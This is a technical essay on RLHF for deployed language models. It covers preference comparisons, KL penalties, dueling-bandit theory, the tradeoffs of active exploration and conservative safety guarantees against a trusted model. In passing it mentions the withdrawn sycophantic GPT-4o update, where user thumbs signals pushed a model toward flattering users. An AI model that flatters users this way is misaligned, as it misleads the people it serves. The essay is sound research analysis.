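# Bounding the harm of active exploration when aligning deployed language models

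## How deployed models learn from comparisons, and what a bound on harm could mean

Companies that offer language models keep adjusting them using human judgments of their responses. These judgments are often comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses one. Training on such choices is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company can do this before release with paid judges, or after release with users.

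A system learns faster if it chooses responses whose comparison should be informative, which researchers call active exploration, than if it shows whatever the current model produces, which is called passive sampling. But an informative response is usually one whose quality is still uncertain, and some of these turn out to be bad. A live user who asked about a medicine or a debt and is comparing the responses may act on a bad one. Several lines of research offer ways to limit this harm, but they limit different quantities, and understanding the differences requires knowing how the learning works.

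### The loop

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, run the loop in a form that is easy to follow:

1. A prompt arrives. (Their system handles prompts in batches of 64.)
2. The current policy writes candidate responses and the system shows two of them. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt; a language model is one. In the plain online version the policy writes sixteen candidates and the system picks two at random. In the exploring version, an estimate of how uncertain the scores are guides the pick.
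3. A judge chooses one of the two, and the system records the choice.
4. The system updates the reward model, a second network that gives each response a score, so that the chosen response gains on the rejected one.
5. The system updates the policy, raising the probability of responses that the reward model expects to win and lowering the probability of those it expects to lose.

The updated policy then answers the next batch, so an error in step 4 can affect the next users almost immediately. Offline RLHF, by contrast, collects all choices between the initial model's responses before training.

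Steps 4 and 5 need a formula that links scores to choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Suppose the two scores are 2 and 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance of winning. If it wins, the reward model gets a small update, with weight 0.27, because that result was likely. If it loses, the update has weight 0.73 and goes in the opposite direction.

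Scores of −9 and −10 also give 73%. Only the difference between scores counts, so comparisons between two dangerous answers can look exactly like comparisons between two excellent ones, and no amount of comparison data can determine the absolute level of the scores. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) have to work around this limitation in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* when they try to certify that exploration stays acceptable.

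The policy update usually carries a penalty as well, known as KL regularization. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the common form, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an existing one, and both averages run over prompts and the new policy's responses. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the existing model gives a response a probability of 1% and the new one gives it 10%, the ratio is 10, its logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ that response pays a penalty of 0.23 points of reward. Asghari and colleagues pull the policy towards a running average of its own past parameters, which slows each step but does not tie the model to where it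 started.

### The loop as a bandit problem

Much of the theory treats this loop as a bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the option it picked. The context is what the learner knows before it picks, which here is the prompt. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options per round and sees only which one won. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the correspondence with language models in detail.

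The usual yardstick is regret, the total shortfall over all rounds between what the system showed and the best it could have shown. For one round with responses $y$ and $y'$, and a best possible response $y^\star$, Liu and colleagues write it as

$$R = r(x,y^\star) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r(x,y) + r(x,y')\right).$$

If the best response would score 3 and the system shows responses that score 2 and 1, the regret is 1.5, the average of the two gaps. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), which studies the choice between six tutoring styles, adds the gaps instead, so its regret would be 3. Both methods count both responses, which is right if a person reads both. But total regret doesn't show how the shortfall is spread. Under the averaging definition, one response that falls 10 points short, paired with the best possible response, adds 5 to the total, the same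 as a hundred rounds in which both responses fall short by 0.05.

A learner never observes the true scores, so it uses confidence bounds, which are upper and lower limits computed from the data so far that enclose the true value with a stated probability. Suppose the bounds place a new response between 0.5 points worse and 2 points better than the usual one. An optimistic algorithm uses the upper limit and shows the response, while a cautious one uses the lower limit and may withhold it. Much of the work on safe exploration is about deciding when the lower limit is good enough.

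Liu and colleagues base the choice of performance measure on who judges the responses. With live users, the quality of every response matters, so the aim is to minimize total regret. With paid annotators, the cost is the labelling, and the quality of the responses they see does not matter as long as the final policy is good. The claim about annotators seems roughly right, since they will not follow a response's advice on a drug dose, but it is a little too simple because they can still find a response distressing.

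Some experiments replace people with simulations. Asghari and colleagues report needing far fewer choices, using a judge built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The tutoring study uses students simulated by a language model. Because no real users take part, these experiments harm nobody, but their results on speed also don't show how much harm the same exploration would do to live users.

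### What companies do with live users

The companies' own descriptions show several routes from a user's reaction to a change in the model.

Side-by-side choices are the closest match to the theory. Users of Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, occasionally see two responses to their prompt and are asked to pick one. According to Google's *Feedback* page, the company records both responses and the choice, among other data, to improve its models. When OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small number of users before launch, it looks at their side-by-side preferences and their thumbs up and down. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company moved a growing share of live traffic to preliminary versions of the model during the first two weeks of November 2025, without announcing it. It also ran blind comparisons, in which users preferred the new model to the old one 64.78% of the time.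 xAI presents those choices as evaluation, and it used other AI models as judges to train the model's style and helpfulness.

Thumbs and emoji reactions are cheaper to collect, and they do enter training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs data among the new reward signals in the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025. More generally, OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on users' conversations unless they opt out, as OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, explains. When a user of Claude presses thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

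Meta has given the most detail. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which responses of the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, a reaction that users leave on about 0.1% of messages. They combined this score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested three weightings on live users, with at least a million prompts in each group. Giving the heart score the heaviest weighting increased hearts by 28%. But the heart and safety scores conflicted, partly because people rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one. For the company's social chat characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, relied mainly on trained annotators' comparisons for the reward because live signals were too noisy. They used predictions of two user signals (a thumbs up, and continuing the chat within ten minutes)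 only to help select training examples. They still tested each new version on live users early, typically with 10% of traffic for a week.

Coding tools learn from what programmers accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests the next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward of a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$. This is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds 25%, so the trained policy shows nothing below that level. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours. The paper describes this as unusual and says most providers use fixed datasets or paid labelers. Cursor, since acquired by SpaceXAI, the maker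 of Grok (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), now applies a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports releasing a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for regressions.

On April 24, 2026, GitHub began training models on individual Copilot users' interactions unless they opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The data include accepted or modified suggestions and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, according to heise's *Only with opt-out*. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub warns that optimizing for acceptance alone can favour many short, simple suggestions, and the company now also measures how much of the accepted text survives in the final code.

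In these accounts, no company describes choosing a response because the user's reaction to it would be informative. The companies draw responses from the current model or a candidate to replace it, and exploration comes from the new version's ordinary variation. However, Liu and colleagues write that ChatGPT asks for comparisons strategically while keeping up the quality of both responses. Companies routinely expose live users to versions of unproven quality, but deliberate exploration on those users is, as far as the companies say, mostly still a proposal.

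### Harm as a cost

None of the signals above measures harm directly. To put a bound on it, one needs a separate quantity: a cost $c(x,y)$ that gives each pair of prompt and response a number, say 1 if the response is harmful under a stated definition and 0 if it is not. The cost has to depend on the prompt. "Two tablets every four hours" is sound advice about some medicines and could poison someone who asked about another. The expected cost of a policy is then

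$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[c(x,y)\right],$$

the average over the prompts that arrive and the responses that the policy gives. With costs of 0 and 1 this is the harm rate, the probability that a response shown to a person is harmful. Expected safety is 1 minus the expected cost.

Everything now turns on where the average goes. The guarantees on offer come in four kinds:

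- A **cumulative guarantee** bounds total performance up to every point in time. In the form that Deb and colleagues use, the running total must stay above a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the trusted model, the existing policy whose behaviour the operator accepts, would have achieved. Good rounds can pay for bad ones, and the running surplus is the safety budget.
- A **per-round guarantee** requires the expected safety of each choice to meet the floor by itself.
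- A **policy-level guarantee** bounds $C(\pi)$ for each policy that the system uses, averaged over its prompts and responses.
- A **marginal guarantee** also averages over the calibration data, the labelled examples that an operator uses to set, for instance, the threshold of a filter. It bounds the harm rate across all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn.

### Ten rounds

Suppose a system runs for ten rounds, each scored by the less safe of the two responses shown. The trusted model has an expected safety of 0.90 on every prompt, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the floor is 0.81 per round, or a harm rate of at most 0.19. (Real rates would be far lower; these numbers keep the arithmetic easy to follow.) In nine rounds, the system matches the trusted model. In the other round, it shows an exploratory response with an expected safety of 0.40, or a 60% chance of harm.

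If the exploratory response comes in round six, the first five rounds each add 0.09 to the safety budget, for a total of 0.45, and round six uses 0.41 of it. The running total is then 4.90, above the required 4.86, and the cumulative guarantee holds in that round and every later one. The per-round guarantee fails because round six contributes only 0.40 to the total, far below the required 0.81. If a single policy produced all ten rounds and the ten prompts are equally common, its harm rate is $(9 \times 0.10 + 0.60)/10 = 0.15$, which satisfies the policy-level guarantee.

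If the same response occurs in round two instead, the cumulative guarantee fails, with 1.30 against a required 1.62, even though the total after ten rounds is unchanged. The policy has not changed, so its harm rate is still 0.15.

Suppose instead that the operator recalibrated the filter just before round six, using an unlucky sample of labelled examples, and noticed the problem one round later. Nine samples in ten would have given a harm rate of 0.10, but this one gives 0.60 on every prompt. The average over samples is 0.15, so the marginal guarantee holds even though the policy in use has a harm rate three times the policy-level limit.

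| The exploratory response | Cumulative | Per-round | Policy-level | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round six, one policy throughout | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| Round two, one policy throughout | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Round six, after an unlucky recalibration | holds | fails | fails | holds |

The scoring rule matters as much as the kind of guarantee. Deb and colleagues, who point out that every comparison goes to a real person, score each pair by its better response, judged on preference rather than harm. Any pair that includes the trusted model's response therefore passes, whatever the other response is. If we applied the same rule to safety, round six would score 0.90 with the trusted response included, and the 60% risk would not be counted.

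Only the per-round guarantee fails in every row, so it is the only one of the four that would have stopped the exploratory response each time. It requires more knowledge than the others, because it needs a lower bound on the safety of this response to this prompt before anyone sees it. It also limits only the probability of harm. Ten independent rounds exactly at the floor of 0.81 leave about a 12% chance that nobody is harmed, compared with 35% under the trusted model. Researchers disagree about which of these guarantees, if any, protects the person who sees the exploratory response.

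## Whether preference learning needs deliberate exploration

If a model could learn equally well from the responses it would have given anyway, nobody would have to see riskier ones, and there would be much less harm to bound. Researchers disagree about whether it can. Some have proofs and experiments in which learning only from those ordinary responses is far too slow. Others have proved that it is enough as long as training keeps the new policy close to the trusted model, usually called the reference policy in these papers.

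### Why passive sampling might fail

A model gets no feedback on a response it never gives. If the trusted model gives the best response to a prompt one time in a million, passive sampling takes about a million draws to produce it once, and until then the learner gets no feedback that would make it more likely.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. In their example, which has only two possible responses, there is a fixed positive probability that every policy online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls at least an eighth of a point short of the best one, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty.

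The length of that failure depends heavily on $\beta$. At 0.02 it lasts about 260 rounds, and at 0.01 about 134,000. Above roughly 0.087 the theorem does not apply. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites best values of around 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, so values this small are used in practice. The comparison is loose, though, because the strength of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards.

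Advocates of exploration want it to help models surpass human ability, as well as to save labels. Xie and colleagues point out that checking a proof is usually easier than writing one, so human judgments could in principle be used to train a model beyond human ability, but only if the model proposes things it would not ordinarily produce. Asghari and colleagues call efficient exploration "a cornerstone on the path to safe artificial superintelligence".

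Liu and colleagues tested deliberate exploration with Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one reward function at random from those that fit the data and acts as if it were the true one. On a summarization task, their system needed fewer comparisons than a passive online method to reach the same win rates. It also beat two earlier exploration methods.

### The Google DeepMind algorithm

The strongest experimental case for deliberate exploration so far comes from Asghari and colleagues. They start from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, which Google had trained on example responses but not yet on preferences. The model generates sixteen candidate responses to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. Alongside its main score, the reward model has an ensemble of 100 extra heads, small networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same choices by the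 judge. Together the heads add well under 5% more parameters. Each head predicts the probability that the judge will prefer one response to the other, and the system shows the judge the pair for which these predictions vary most.

This rule differs from showing the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. If all 100 heads predict 50% for a pair, the variance is zero, and the system has little to learn because the heads already agree that the responses are about equally good. If half of the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and the judge's choice will show which half was closer.

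In one of the paper's examples, the task is to say whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral". Responses in informative pairs tend to disagree in substance, so if the question has one right answer, a person shown such a pair sees at least one wrong response.

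A simulated judge made one choice for each of the experiment's 200,000 training prompts. The experiment measured the win rate, the average probability over 1,000 fresh prompts that the judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. The exploring version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

Exploration accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction, because the exploring version also learns online. Asghari and colleagues plot online learning without exploration as a separate curve and write that all the alternatives do much better than offline training, but they don't report how much online updating alone reduces the number of choices needed. Online training also needed a fix unrelated to exploration. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, and adding a small positive constant to each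 learning signal prevented this.

The paper's other headline number, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. The team fitted the formula

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rate $w$ after $n$ choices, with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method, and extended the curves. On the extended curves, a million choices with exploration match a billion without. The training set had 200,000 prompts, so the projection stretches the exploring curve by a factor of five and the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. For the saving to grow from 10 to 1,000 over that range, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large with exploration as without, and both curves have to keep their shape. That may happen, but the tenfold figure is the one with data behind it. Earlier exploring methods, by the same team's count, saved a factor of two to five on a narrower range of prompts.

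The most uncertain pair may not be the right one to show. Liu and colleagues report that a similar rule, which always shows the pair with the most uncertain preference, was not the best choice even when judged only by the quality of the final model.

### Optimism bonuses and their failures

Many exploring algorithms are optimistic, meaning that they favour uncertain responses that might be good. The user benefits if such a response is good, but if it is bad, the learner finds that out and the user is worse off.

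Xie and colleagues' XPO algorithm explores deliberately by adding one term to the objective of online DPO. In each round, it shows one response from the current policy and one from the trusted model. The added term lowers the probability of the trusted model's responses, which shifts probability towards responses that model rarely gives. With this term, the guarantee no longer requires the trusted model to give good responses reasonably often. This is awkward for limiting harm, because the term also pushes the policy away from the only responses whose safety the operator has already accepted.

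*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, where $N$ is an estimate of how often a prompt and response have come up together and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda = 1$, a new response gets ten times the bonus of one that has come up 99 times. The bonus does not depend on how the response would affect the person reading it.

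XPO has little experimental support. Xie and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, using another AI model as the judge. The model trained with XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same training without the exploration bonus. Xie and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ by three or four points, more than either gain.

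The theory also had a weakness, because the error bound for XPO contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the number needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with $e^{4R_{\max}}$. Widening the range from 1 to 3 multiplies that number by about 3,000 through this factor alone.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is 5 points worse than another wins about once in 150 comparisons, and one that is 6 points worse wins about once in 400. Distinguishing the two gaps therefore takes hundreds of comparisons, nearly all with the same result. Xie and colleagues called this exponential dependence on the reward range intrinsic to the model. But *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* introduced SE-POPO, an algorithm that needs a number of comparisons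 that grows only polynomially with the range. The improvement matters most when preferences are lopsided, as with questions that have an objectively correct answer.

Li and Yan found a more basic problem, which is that optimism can lead to the wrong comparisons. In their first example there are three responses: $a_0$, worth 1 point, and $a_1$ and $a_2$, worth 0. The algorithm, a relative of XPO called VPO, draws both responses from its current policy and measures its uncertainty relative to a fixed mix of responses, which can be $a_0$ alone. It proceeds as follows:

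1. In the first round, the policy is uniform. With probability $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$, neither response shown is $a_0$.
2. The algorithm now knows something about $a_1$ against $a_2$ but nothing about either against $a_0$. Because both might be much better than $a_0$, the optimistic policy favours them.
3. It therefore compares $a_1$ with $a_2$ again, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty that made them attractive. The probability of showing $a_0$ falls to at most $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the algorithm allows for.

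With probability at least $4/(9e)$, or about 16%, the policy stays at least half a point short of the best one for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

XPO avoids this problem by always including a response from the trusted model, but Li and Yan give a second example where that design also struggles. If the trusted model almost always gives a terrible response, almost every comparison sets a decent response against a terrible one, and the learner finds out very little about which decent response is best. This result is weaker, because the guaranteed shortfall is only 0.01 points, with a probability of at least 1 in 64, and few operators would trust such a model. Li and Yan's own method compares responses from two successive policies, and they prove a regret bound that is polynomial in all the parameters for the simple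 case without prompts.

These proofs count against particular bonuses, not against exploration in general. The rule that Asghari and colleagues use would probably escape the three-response trap. If the policy starts out uniform, $a_0$ would be among the sixteen candidates 99.8% of the time, and once the heads agreed about $a_1$ and $a_2$, a pair containing $a_0$ would have the largest variance. But a rule that only picks among candidates can't help when the policy almost never generates the response that needs exploring.

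### The case for greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the KL penalty already provides enough exploration. Their algorithm fits a reward model to all the choices so far, computes the policy that would be best if that model were exactly right, and draws the first response in each comparison from that policy. The second response comes from the trusted model. The algorithm uses no exploration bonus or confidence bound. It is "greedy" because it treats the estimated rewards as correct, though the policy remains random.

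The argument rests on a short lemma. Write $\eta = 1/\beta$, so that a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any reward function $f$, the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi_f(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta f(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{\eta f}$ over the trusted model's responses. Because $f$ lies between 0 and 1, both $e^{\eta f}$ and its average lie between 1 and $e^{\eta}$. Dividing one by the other gives

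$$e^{-\eta} \le \frac{\pi_f(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le e^{\eta}.$$

So every policy that could be optimal gives each response at least a fraction $e^{-\eta}$ of its probability under the trusted model. The same limits also cap how much probability a harmful response can gain. Whatever its current reward estimate, the learner keeps sampling from all the responses the trusted model covers, which corrects mistakes in the reward model without deliberate exploration. In an ordinary bandit, the best policy always picks one option, so a greedy learner can settle permanently on the wrong one.

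Wu and colleagues use this lemma to prove that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$. Doubling the rounds from 10,000 to 20,000 adds no more to the bound than doubling them from 1,000 to 2,000. The theorem gives the bound as $O(e^{\eta}\, d \log(NT/\delta))$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, $N$ is their number and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. For the Bradley–Terry model, however, the proof gives a constant of $4\eta e^{2\eta+1}$, which grows much faster than $e^{\eta}$.

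| $\eta$ | Penalty $\beta$ | Limits on the likelihood ratio | Where a response with 1% probability can end up | Constant in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 to 2.7 | 0.37% to 2.7% | 80 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0067 to 148 | 0.007% to 60% | 1.2 million |
| 50 | 0.02 | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ to $5 \times 10^{21}$ | almost 0% to almost 100% | $10^{46}$ |

The argument works well at $\eta = 1$, but the policy can hardly change there. At $\eta = 5$ a rare response can become the usual one, which is closer to what people want from training, but the bound is much weaker. The shortfall in a single round can't exceed 2 on this scale, since the reward and the scaled penalty each account for at most 1, so total regret over $T$ rounds is trivially at most $2T$. With modest values of $d = 10$ and a logarithm of 20, the argument bounds total regret by about 16,000 at $\eta = 1$, which improves on the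 trivial bound after 8,000 rounds. At $\eta = 5$ that takes about 120 million rounds. At $\eta = 50$, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.02$, the bound has no practical use.

Wu and colleagues say they do not know whether the exponential factor is necessary, so their bound doesn't show that greedy sampling performs badly. In their simulations with six fixed responses and $\eta = 1$, greedy sampling had only slightly higher total regret than optimistic methods. It also converged at $\eta = 2$ and 3. The theorem about online DPO suggests that some exponential factor is unavoidable for methods that add no exploration, because online DPO's failure lasts for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\eta/8}$ rounds in the same notation.

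The two sides' theorems are therefore compatible. Greedy sampling has a useful guarantee when $\eta$ is around 1. In the known counterexample, passive sampling fails for long enough to matter only when $\eta$ is around 50 or more. Neither side has proved much about values in between, and the dispute is about how far a company wants the model to move from its starting point.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) makes a stronger case for greedy learning by redefining regret to count only the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest. Total regret then stays below a fixed number however long learning continues, provided that the set of candidate reward functions contains the true one and that, under every candidate, the best response beats the rest by some minimum margin. In a simulation with six responses and $\eta$ between 1 and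 3, the error was close to zero well before round 100.

The fixed number can be very large. For pairwise comparisons with rewards within 1 point of their average, it contains a factor of $e^{8\eta}$, which is about 3,000 at $\eta = 1$ and $2 \times 10^{17}$ at $\eta = 5$. The simulation suggests that real performance is far better than this factor implies. The larger limitation for live users is that, as Kang states, the bound does not cover the responses that the system samples to collect feedback. People see those responses while the system learns.

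He also proves that, under the same assumptions, the expected error of offline learning falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, even if every response comes from the trusted starting model. In principle, a company could then find the best response without showing anyone a response that the starting model would not have written. But the guarantee covers only responses within that model's range, and it relies on the minimum margin. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the offline method was the one that needed 200,000 choices.

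### Comparisons times harm rate

The best safety argument for exploring is a matter of counting. If a method needs $n$ comparisons, shows two responses in each, and has harm rate $h$ over the responses shown, the expected number of harmful responses is

$$H = 2nh.$$

Active exploration therefore does less total harm than passive sampling whenever

$$\frac{h_{\text{active}}}{h_{\text{passive}}} < \frac{n_{\text{passive}}}{n_{\text{active}}}.$$

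If exploration needs a tenth as many comparisons as passive sampling, it shows fewer harmful responses in total as long as its harm rate is less than ten times as high. For example, if passive sampling needs 200,000 comparisons of two responses each and 0.1% of responses are harmful, it shows 400 harmful responses. An exploration method that needs 20,000 comparisons shows 120 at a harm rate of 0.3%, and reaches 400 only at 1%.

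The Google DeepMind algorithm shows two of sixteen candidate responses, so its selection step can multiply the harm rate by at most eight compared with random selection, as long as the policy writing the candidates is equally safe in both cases. If a policy's harm rate is $h$, sixteen candidates contain $16h$ harmful responses on average. A rule that showed every harmful candidate it could would show at most $16h$ harmful responses per pair on average, or $8h$ per response, while picking two at random gives $h$ per response. A rule that selects for disagreement could come close to this limit. If fifteen candidates give the right dose of a medicine and one gives a dangerous dose, random selection shows the dangerous one an eighth of the time, but the variance rule may show it every time until the heads learn that it loses.

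The tenfold saving can't be weighed directly against the factor of eight, because the saving is relative to offline training and the factor of eight is relative to online training with random pairs. If online updating alone saved a factor of four, exploration would add only a factor of 2.5, and the harm rate could rise no more than 2.5 times before exploration increased total harm. The limit of eight doesn't apply to optimism bonuses, because they change the policy that writes the responses.

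A second problem arises when the judges are live users, because a user who is not part of a comparison still gets an answer, whereas a paid annotator who is no longer needed sees nothing. In the example, exploration saves 180,000 comparisons, but each of those users still sees one ordinary response. At the ordinary harm rate of 0.1%, 180 of these responses are harmful. The exploratory comparisons can then add only 220 harmful responses before the total passes the 400 expected without exploration, so the break-even harm rate is 0.55% instead of 1%. In general, if exploration cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of $k$, its harm rate can be at most $(k+1)/2$ times the ordinary one. This limit is 5.5 times for $k = 10$, but only 1.5 to 3 times for the two- to fivefold savings in earlier work. Getting a better model sooner would help the case for exploring if that model were also safer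 for everyone who used it afterwards, which it may be, but it could equally be more popular and less safe.

The counting argument also applies only to totals. Users who take part in the exploratory comparisons face the higher rate regardless of the total.

We don't know whether exploration passes even the test of totals, because none of the results above includes a harm rate. Asghari and colleagues measure only the win rate. They compute it from each trained policy's most predictable output, so it doesn't describe the more varied pairs that the judge saw during training. Xie and colleagues test mainly on academic and chat benchmarks, and Bai and colleagues report results on instruction-following and academic ones. Liu and colleagues mainly report win rates and numbers of comparisons. In the simulations of Kang and of Wu and colleagues, the responses are lists of five numbers, so none of them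 can be harmful.

The missing figure should be easy to obtain. A team that has already run these algorithms against a simulated judge could score every response shown during training for harm, separately for offline training, online training with random pairs and online training with exploration. This would expose nobody to harmful responses. The team could then compare the ratio of the last two harm rates with the number of comparisons that exploration saves.

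## Conservative bandits and a floor set by the trusted model

Conservative bandit algorithms set a limit on harm before an experiment starts, whereas counting harmful responses afterward prevents none of them. Their cumulative guarantee requires total performance to always stay above a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the trusted model's, so earlier good responses can offset a later bad one.

### The original test

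Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits* (a different team from the one that analysed greedy sampling), introduce the problem with a fictional company called Zonlex. Its website earns a small payment for every click, and the manager suspects that other page designs would earn more. But bandit algorithms experiment wildly at first, and Zonlex cannot afford to be more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. The manager needs an algorithm that satisfies

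$$v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_t \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\, t\, v_{\text{old}} \quad \text{after every round } t,$$

where $v_{\text{old}}$ is the expected reward of the existing design, $v_i$ is the expected reward of the design shown in round $i$, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The left side minus the right side is the safety budget. Because the constraint uses expected rewards, an unlucky run of clicks cannot break it.

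Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows in each round:

1. It computes a confidence interval for the reward of each design from the results so far.
2. It picks the design with the highest upper limit, as an ordinary optimistic algorithm would.
3. It adds up the lower limits for everything it has shown and for the design it has just picked, then subtracts the floor $(1-\alpha)\, t\, v_{\text{old}}$.
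4. If the result is zero or more, it shows the new design. Otherwise it shows the existing one, which adds $\alpha v_{\text{old}}$ to the budget.

Suppose the existing design earns 0.5 per round, and each showing adds 0.05 to the margin above the floor. An untried design has a lower limit of 0 and could use up 0.45 of that margin, so the algorithm has to show the existing design nine times first. At the start, one round in ten is therefore exploratory. Zonlex could do the same with an ordinary A/B test on 10% of its traffic, which Wu and colleagues mention as standard practice. Meta's trials of new chat characters on 10% of traffic would also meet such a floor, even if the new version were worthless.

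The budget allows more exploration in later rounds because step 3 also applies the latest lower limits to past rounds. When a design turns out to be nearly as good as the existing one, the algorithm recovers most of the budget it had set aside for that design. Showing a design whose lower limit is above 0.45 uses none of the budget. Wu and colleagues compare this with a cruder method that shows only the existing design until the budget could cover the worst loss from all later exploration. That method also respects the floor, but its caution multiplies the regret bound, while Conservative UCB's caution only adds a term to it.

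The approach depends on the existing system being acceptable. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, explicitly assume this in their work on search rankings. They assume that a company has a baseline whose actions it can always run without risk, so safety is relative to that baseline. If the trusted model gives a wrong dose in 1% of its answers about medicines, continuing to do so counts as safe.

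### Prompts, checkpoints and conversations

Zonlex shows everyone the same page, but a chatbot receives a different prompt each time. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extend the test to this case. They describe each option in each context by a list of features and assume that its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for every option and context, so feedback on one prompt helps predict rewards on others.

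Their algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a confidence set of all the weights compatible with the data. Before it explores, it finds the weights in this set that minimize the total reward of its exploratory choices, and it goes ahead only if the floor would still hold under those weights. It adds the trusted policy's rewards separately and treats them as known, on the grounds that a company has plenty of data on a system it already runs. If those rewards are unknown, a second version uses a lower bound for the learner's total and an upper bound for the trusted policy's. Both versions fall back on the trusted policy only a finite number of times, however long they run.

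In practice, CLUCB can stay with the trusted policy for far longer than the constraint requires. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) attribute this to loose lower bounds on performance and to considering only the most optimistic option and the trusted one. Their algorithm estimates past performance from the rewards it received, minus an allowance for luck. It also chooses the most promising option from all those that pass the constraint test.

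They also relax the constraint to apply only at checkpoints, because a manager may check performance only every few days. Between checkpoints, the algorithm can fall below the required performance, provided that running the trusted policy until the next checkpoint would make up the shortfall. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1,000 rounds between checkpoints, it could show 50 worthless responses in the first 50 rounds and still meet the constraint. This makes sense for revenue, which a company can earn back. But if the responses were harmful, better service for the next 950 users would not help the first 50.

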